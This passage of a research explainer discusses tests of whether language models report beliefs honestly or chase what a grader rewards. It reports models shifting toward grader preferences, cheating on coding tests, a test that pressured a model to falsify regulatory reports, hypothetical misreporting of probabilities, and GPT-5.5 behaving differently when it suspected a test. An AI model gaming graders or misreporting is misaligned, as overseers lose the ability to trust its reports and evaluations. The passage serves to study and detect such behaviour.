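In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Neither test involved stated probabilities, but a model with this tendency might report honestly only when it believed honesty earned a better score.

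The method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained separately. These models had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

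The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could simply mean that the documents failed to implant the beliefs. More capable models might also notice that the beliefs were implanted.

### What these tests can't rule out

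A model can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests while misreporting its probabilities. Suppose it adds ten points to each of its beliefs (up to 100%) and diagnoses a disease whenever it believes the chance is above 50%. It then makes the diagnosis whenever it reports more than 60%, just as an honest model with a threshold of 60% would. The tests can't distinguish these models because they don't specify the model's preferences.

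A model that believes 30%, reports 40% and then acts on the 40% would also pass. If its beliefs were accurate, a calibration check would show that its forecasts were too high, but an honest model that overestimated the risk would produce the same data. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the test for unreported information.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Its choice therefore didn't show what it would do without that suspicion.

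Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. But Yamin and colleagues note that this requires labeled examples, which bring in outside information, so the probe's output may not be the model's own belief. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. A similar experiment could test whether a model's reported risk and its decision depend on the same internal estimate.
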